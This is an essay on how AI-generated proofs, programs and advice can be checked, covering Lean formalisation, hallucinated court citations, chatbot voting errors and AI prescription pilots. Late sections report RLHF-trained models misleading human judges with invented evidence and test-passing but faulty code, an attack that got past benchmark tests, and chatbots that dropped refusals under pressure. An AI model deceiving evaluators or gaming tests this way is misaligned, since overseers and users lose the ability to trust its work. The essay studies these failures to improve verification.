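The unforced problem was open in September but may have been solved since. In late November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) cited an announcement by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, of a blow-up without any force. The speed in the announced blow-up grows more slowly than in OpenAI's solution, so it is not simply OpenAI's flow with the force removed.

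Checking the Lean code could not have revealed the disagreement about the force, because even if the code matches the Clay text exactly, that text can differ from what specialists wanted to know.

### Where the paper and the code differ

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code and found two places where they differ. A reader might assume that one is a translation of the other, because OpenAI released them together.

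The first is a technical estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns an operator N, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and asks how large the result can be when one reverses this operation. The paper states that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

where ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The closest theorem in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4. This makes it weaker, since it requires control of one more derivative of F.

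The difference comes from how the two proofs bound a series. Both split F into waves and bound each wave's contribution by a power of its frequency, −3 in the paper and −4 in the Lean code. In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so with the paper's power the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³, or 1/r², which is finite. The power −3 is therefore enough, and the paper's stronger estimate looks right. The extra derivative used in the Lean proof does no harm, because F has derivatives of every order.

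The second difference is more substantial. As part of a proof that two solutions must be identical, the paper bounds the effect of the pressure far from the vortex. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about a standard operation called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean code uses an argument that needs only an easier case of that theorem. Such detours are unsurprising, since every theorem a formal proof uses must already be in Lean or be formally proved too.

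Bastounis and his co-authors explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the "results presented in" its papers, which doesn't necessarily mean that it translates each argument. On that reading, the differences don't contradict anything OpenAI said, but they do mean that the successful Lean check is no evidence for these two passages of the paper.

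They looked for differences by asking GPT-6 Astra to compare the texts, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. Confirming the mismatches by hand was slow and delicate, but a language model can evidently help find places where a translation differs from the original.

How much the differences matter depends on what people use from the paper. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) uses OpenAI's main theorem to insert a blow-up that occupies a bounded region into other flows. This requires somewhat more than the result given in the repository's summary of the formal results, which is only that no smooth solution lasts forever. Constantin and colleagues rely on several intermediate statements in the written paper and say they have not verified the construction. Readers like these need OpenAI's paper to be right, or at least need a formal version of the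 statements they use.

The best support for the written argument comes from people who have reworked it. Lei and Ren published a two-part exposition of OpenAI's construction and then a simplified, self-contained proof. Their proof replaces several stages of the original, so it supports the overall strategy but not every lemma.

### Harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Their argument generalises the example of the number that does not exist. Imagine a numbered list of all polynomials in ten variables with whole-number coefficients. A textbook takes polynomial number e and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

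pₑ(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. Before translating any sentence about n, they argue, a system has to know whether n exists. In other words, it has to know whether there is some n such that for all x₁, …, x₉ the polynomial is not zero.

One can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a similar search cannot confirm that n exists, because even a single candidate leaves infinitely many combinations of x₁, …, x₉ to rule out. Bastounis and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every e, even with a perfect solver for the halting problem. The problem gets harder, without limit, as definitions add more alternations of "there is" and "for all".

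The theorem is about a single procedure that has to be right for every polynomial on the list, so it implies almost nothing about one particular text. For x + y = n, anyone can see that the number doesn't exist. Textbook authors normally prove that a number exists before they use it, and when they don't, human readers face the same limit as a machine. The theorem also applies only to a system that must always give a definite answer. It doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I can't tell", just as the proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't cover a model that can abstain.

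A translator might preserve the meaning without settling the question by writing "if n exists, then…" in front of the remark. Bastounis and his co-authors could object that this changes the text, which assumes that n exists. But undecidable questions didn't cause the differences they found in OpenAI's proof, which arose in a process that, by their own account, accepts any proof that compiles.

### Checking a translation

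Mei and Douglas combine several checks on formal statements. One language model directly compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the code comments, and a judge compares the translation with the original. A numerical check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. Finally, a vacuity check tests for empty statements. If a proof is available, this check replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs Lean again. If the proof still passes, the assumptions probably contradict each other, as they did for the Fresnel zeros.

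A statement passes only if no check flags it. The table compares this method with a single judgement by GPT-5.5 on three sets of statements that people had labeled.

| Statements | Wrong among accepted, combined checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct ones flagged, combined checks | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
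| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method misses fewer errors but also flags many more statements labeled correct. This is partly inevitable, because the method includes GPT-5.5's direct judgement and each further check can only add flags. Many of the apparent false alarms identified real defects, however. Experts who reviewed the flags on the graduate problems found 61 defects in statements labeled correct. In a separate set of 617 statements from six research projects, they found 205 defects.

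Some of those defects were in the original mathematics. In one problem, the Lean translation faithfully reproduced a bound that was supposed to hold for every function of a certain kind. The numerical check showed that the function eᶻ violates the bound, which none of the language models had detected. But a numerical check tests only the points it samples, so if a translation wrongly includes a single point where an equation fails, the check will probably miss it. It also can't test many statements, such as those about infinite sums.

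Checking a written proof takes more work, because each step needs its own translation. In the cubic example, the false factorisation would become a separate claim that no revision could get Lean to accept. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. It divides a proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones, and counts Lean's result only if the translation scores well for faithfulness. The task is to find the first error in a proof or report that there is none. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the system was exactly right on 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style problems, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, it scored 84.5%, against 75.0%.

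Mao and colleagues set out five conditions that a formal proof has to meet if it is to follow a written one:

- The formal version covers the whole written proof.
- Each part into which it divides the proof makes a single claim.
- Each formal claim and its assumptions match the written ones.
- The claims come in the same order.
- Any theorem the author cites appears before the step that relies on it.

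A script can check three of the conditions (coverage, order and citations), but human experts have to judge the other two. Mao and his co-authors applied the conditions to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. For example, Lean would accept a short proof that flips a triangle over to show that if two of its angles are equal, so are two of its sides, but their version follows Euclid's argument by contradiction sentence by sentence. In the 92 propositions they found at least 52 gaps, including two mistakes in the English translation. They think complete faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps that the written one leaves open.

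Another option is to ask the person who wrote the proof whether the formal version matches what they meant. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for mathematics students that displays, in ordinary language, how the system has interpreted each of their steps. A student can then notice if Lean has checked a claim she did not make. This works well when the author is present and understands the proof, but an AI-generated proof may have no such author.

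### Tested and verified programs

The same question applies to programs, and the usual checks on them are weaker. Developers mostly run a program on some inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Suppose a model writes a program for the dates of American federal elections, and the program always returns the first Tuesday in November. It gives the right date for 2018, 2020, 2024, 2026 and 2028, so a tester who checked only those years would find nothing wrong. For 2022 it gives November 1, but the election was on November 8, because the law specifies the Tuesday after the first Monday. The program would next give a wrong date for a regular federal election in 2044.

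The assurance from random tests can be calculated. A program that fails on a fraction q of inputs passes n random tests with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a program fails on 0.3% of inputs, it has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. So 1,000 passes make a failure rate much above 0.3% unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. This also assumes that testers draw inputs in the same proportions as users will, which they rarely do.

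Tests on AI benchmarks have similar holes. The automated attack on a software benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey got past the tests for 28.5% of tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often models submit wrong repairs in ordinary use.

Formal verification can cover every input. Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The developer writes an exact specification, and the checker accepts a proof only if it shows that the program meets the specification in all cases. But if the specification defines election day as the first Tuesday in November, the faulty election program will meet it for every year. A specification can also omit a requirement that seemed too obvious to state. If it requires a sorting program only to produce a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty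 list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Cook expects verifying software, such as a contract program with a maximum liability, to be easier than formalising mathematical research. That may be true of the proofs, but software specifications are often harder to write. The Riemann hypothesis is a single sentence with an exact meaning. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what a hospital's booking system should do, and doctors and patients might not agree on one. Developers can still verify individual properties, such as that the system never shows one patient another patient's records.

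### Whether a verified answer is enough

Even if a formal statement is faithful, it may have a proof that nobody understands. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, argued in a public declaration that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop. Mao and colleagues quote a similar view from the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Citing Tao, they add that a human author can explain the insights behind a proof, while current AI tools remain black boxes.

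A verdict can be enough for someone who only wants to use the result. One reader of Computational Complexity compares AI proofs to the Risch algorithm, which computers use to find integrals. The algorithm gives no insight into the answer, but many people just need the integral. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* similarly treats OpenAI's theorem as a component whose inner workings matter little.

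Mathematicians have also begun to use Lean to claim a result before anyone has explained it. Computational Complexity notes that Buckmaster released three results that Lean had verified on September 7 and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. According to Quanta Magazine, he told readers that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop" and apologised for it. In the past, an author who couldn't explain a proof could rarely convince anyone that it was correct.

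OpenAI's paper includes a physical description of the blow-up and a long outline of the argument, so the proof is not a complete black box. Zhang (2026), in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, writes that it already offers fresh ideas, even while specialists are still checking it. Within days, Constantin and his co-authors used the description of the vortex's symmetric core and growth rates to show that the force is essential. They could not have done this from the Lean result alone. Mathematicians who want to do similar work on the Riemann proof have to begin with its 17 million lines of code.

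## Checking facts, advice and judgements

People can't state a claim like "this cream will clear your acne" as a theorem and check it in Lean, so they have to consult a record, run an experiment or rely on somebody's judgement. Records come closest to a proof checker, because a computer can search them in seconds.

### Court cases that do not exist

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases* database). Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

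The copies proved nothing, because they came from the same program as the citations. A court database is an external standard, and looking up six cases in one takes a few minutes. The lawyers said their research subscription was limited, but a limited subscription no longer prevents this check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with the more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Somebody still has to investigate flagged citations, because no collection is complete.

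People have kept citing invented cases in court filings anyway. Damien Charlotin, the HEC Paris researcher who maintains the database, had identified 2,334 cases with hallucinated material by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count is now falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first seven weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

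Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Days later, The Guardian revealed that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

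The fall is probably real, but the database mainly covers errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Invented cases are the easiest errors to notice, because an opposing lawyer who looks one up won't find it. Subtler errors could become more common without changing the count much.

References are easy to check, but an editor can publish a paper without looking up any of them, whereas Lean has to check a proof's steps before accepting it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

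### Real cases that say something else

In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees complained that some of the quotations in the plaintiffs' brief were made up, as were some of the legal rules it relied on. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and had not verified the citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his later correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa also reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

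The cases he cited were real, so a lookup would have found every one of them. Somebody had to read the decisions and compare them with the brief to discover the problem. If a brief cites 30 cases and a lawyer needs 20 minutes to find and read the relevant part of each, the reading takes ten hours, while looking up the citations might take five minutes.

Reading the cited case is sometimes not enough either, because a later court may have overturned it in a separate decision. Lawyers check for this with a "citator", an index that tracks how later decisions treated earlier ones. Hicks also describes research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. No record shows that a concession was unwise, so only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

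### When and how to vote

In the October 2026 test of voting information, 13.9% of answers from seven chatbots and search tools were outdated or wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

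Error rates differed widely between systems. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

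Grading such answers takes a lot of work. For its own test in June, ISD compiled complete reference answers to 150 questions about ten states, using official websites and reports of pending lawsuits. Seven analysts then compared 1,800 answers with them. A voter can check a single answer more easily, since the state's election website usually has the information. But checking a registration deadline there takes about as long as looking it up without the chatbot, whereas a sudoku is quicker to check than to solve.

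An accurate answer can also be unclear or leave out information a voter needs, and a checker that looks only for false statements would not catch the omission. In ISD's test, 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were unclear or left out something important, such as a deadline or an option for proving identity. CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which the error rates of two models had dropped to zero. But when researchers asked ChatGPT for the candidates in primary races for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time.

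### Prescriptions

Clinical trials can establish that a cream works for most people with acne. Whether it will suit a particular patient is a judgement that can be checked some weeks later by looking at the patient's skin. In October 2026, Utah began testing whether AI can make that judgement. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the service, run by Nolla Health, in which the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

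An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The formula for random tests of a program also shows how much such reviews can establish. If reviewers examine n typical decisions and find no mistakes, a high error rate becomes unlikely, but a rare error could easily have stayed out of sight:

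| Decisions reviewed, all found correct | Error rates this makes unlikely (under a 5% chance) | Chance of missing an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | above 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | above 0.6% | 61% |

Reviewing a 10% sample of renewals may well be enough for an acne cream, because most mistakes will do little harm. Medicines for diabetes and high blood pressure, which Doctronic's service can renew, leave less room for error. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. When reviewers did find one, the patient would usually have received the medicine already.

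In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* and the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), show. Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. The state then added three more pilots in October, including Nolla's, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

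Reviewing physicians compare the AI's decision with the one they would have made, which is quicker than waiting to see how the patient does but doesn't measure the patient's outcome. Doctronic says that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Reading that figure as accuracy assumes that the physicians are right, and the figure also needs a baseline. If physicians approved 97% of renewal requests, a program that approved every request would match them 97% of the time. Physicians who see only what the patient told the system would also miss an allergy that the patient forgot to mention.

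People can fail to benefit from a language model that performs well on its own. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and what to do next. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and some overlooked a correct suggestion in the model's reply.

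The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a hospital that had checked only the models' own answers would have expected its patients to do very well.

### Where people disagree about what is right

The choice of standard can affect a test result more than the answers do. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. When its researchers also judged bias and choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. At least 54% of the answers therefore failed only on bias or sourcing, and someone with different standards for these might have passed many of them.

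Voting advice is a clearer case. A checker can establish what a candidate said about abortion, how she voted, and whether she is on the ballot, but not whether a voter should care more about abortion or the cost of living. Even if a chatbot gets every fact right, its recommendation of a candidate still depends on some weighting of the issues, and no record shows which weighting is correct.

Consistency is easier to check, because nobody has to decide which answer is best. NPR asked five chatbots about races in New York while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, four of them produced lists for the liberal and the conservative after two or three prompts, often once the reporters said they were in a hurry. None did so for the independent. These four did not stick to their refusals, and we can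 see that without deciding whether chatbots should recommend candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.

*MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a much larger study, which found that chatbots were "sensitive to steering". This is a good reason for caution, but consistent answers would be a weaker reason to trust a chatbot, since one that favored the same party every time would pass any test of consistency.

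### How readers judge a fluent answer

Most answers are never formally checked, so the reader has to decide whether to believe them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

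This suggests that readers respond sensibly to signs of doubt when they see them. They overestimated the model partly because its usual explanations contained too few.

Training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make the problem worse, since raters can reward only what they believe is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge two kinds of output from models with and without this training: answers to questions about long passages, and computer programs. The judges had three to ten minutes for each. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

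The researchers had not trained the models to deceive anyone, but the models learned habits that worked on hurried judges. They defended wrong answers about the passages with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests a judge would think of while failing on other inputs. The models were small by current standards. Judges with more time might have done better, but few people spend even three minutes checking a chatbot's answer.

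People who consult chatbots do not necessarily end up misinformed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that people who used chatbots to look into political issues learned about as much as people who searched the internet. Voters who had used AI to research candidates also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it let them vote with more confidence, though their confidence is not evidence that the answers were accurate. A source can be wrong fairly often and still leave its readers better informed, as newspapers have long shown. The risk is greater when someone acts on a single answer, such as a deadline or a dose.

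### Retrieval with citations

One way developers can reduce the number of errors that reach readers is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents before it answers and cites what it finds. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Magesh and colleagues reported that legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. They counted both false answers and answers that the cited source did not support. Retrieval mostly prevents invented cases, so a larger share of the remaining errors are like the Delaware one, which take longer to find.

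ISD let the models it tested search the web, and their citations were a poor guide to their accuracy. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, cited very different numbers and types of sources. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that an early 2026 study for The New York Times found that Google's AI Overviews frequently gave answers their sources did not support.

Sometimes the source supports the answer but is itself wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't on the ballot. Many errors came from websites that had incorrect information and also appeared to be partly written by AI. A reader who followed the link would have found the same error and might have taken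 it for confirmation.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Comparing repeated answers catches errors that vary between attempts, but in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues it missed about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers. Retrieval can weaken this check. If both attempts to look up a deadline find the same outdated web page, they will give the same wrong date.

Another model can grade the answer. ISD used one to classify responses to misleading questions, and analysts who reviewed a 5% sample judged its classifications 92% to 100% accurate. That sample contained only about 30 responses. A grader wrong one time in ten would still get 30 out of 30 right about 4% of the time, so the true accuracy could be somewhat lower than that range. For ordinary voting questions, ISD used a model only to flag possible problems and left the decision to people.

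A grader's mistakes matter most when the model that wrote the answer makes the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, and a grader with unrelated errors would accept one of them. If the grader instead makes the same mistake as the model on six of them, it will probably accept at least those six. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but other models may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

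An American lawyer relied on the most extreme version of this check. His law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft, so he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $1,000 after finding seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Claude might have done much better if the lawyer had given it the text of the decisions. A grader that can read the sources has information that the writer may have lacked, whereas a grader working from memory mostly repeats claims that models already tend to make.

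### Expert rubrics

A rubric breaks an expert's judgement into separate criteria that a grader can check. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. For example, if a user describes a neighbor who has collapsed, a criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance. A language model then decides which criteria an answer meets. The model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

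Rubrics can catch omissions, which most other checks miss. ISD's reference answers worked similarly, revealing the 16% of responses that were correct but unclear or incomplete. However, experts have to think about each question in advance. A developer can use the 5,000 conversations to compare models, but a patient with a new question has no rubric for it. A rubric also rewards whatever the experts who wrote it considered important. If most physicians share an outdated belief about a drug, the criteria will probably contain it, and a model trained on the same textbooks will get full marks for repeating it.

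Disagreement among physicians also limits verification. When two competent doctors differ on whether an answer was cautious enough, improving the grader's accuracy can't settle the question, because there is no agreed judgement to grade against.

### Human experts speak fluently too

People rely every day on doctors, lawyers and financial advisers who speak confidently about things their clients can't check, so it may seem unfair to demand all this of language models. The prosecutor in London and the lawyer in Delaware, both experienced professionals, gave courts false information about the law.

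Experts have something to lose when they give bad advice. A doctor can lose her license, and a lawyer who misleads a court may be fined and named in the newspapers. This gives them a reason to say "I don't know", much as models would have under the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose. When a chatbot invents a case that ends up in a court filing, courts have so far punished the person who signed the filing rather than the chatbot. This gives lawyers a reason to check, but most people who file invented cases are not lawyers and have no professional reputation to protect.

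Reputation and liability also depend on checks, because they discipline an expert only if somebody discovers the mistake. They therefore work well for invented cases, which opposing lawyers look for, and badly for an unwise concession that nobody notices. Fines of $1,000 or $2,500 are also small compared with the cost of ten hours of a lawyer's time for every brief.

One advantage of models is that researchers can put the same 150 questions about voting to six of them and publish the results. Nobody has done that with the neighbors, relatives and local officials whom voters would otherwise ask. But a test score describes one version of a model on one set of questions, and companies replace their models every few months. By contrast, a family doctor who has practiced for 20 years has a track record with her own patients, and she usually hears when a treatment doesn't work.
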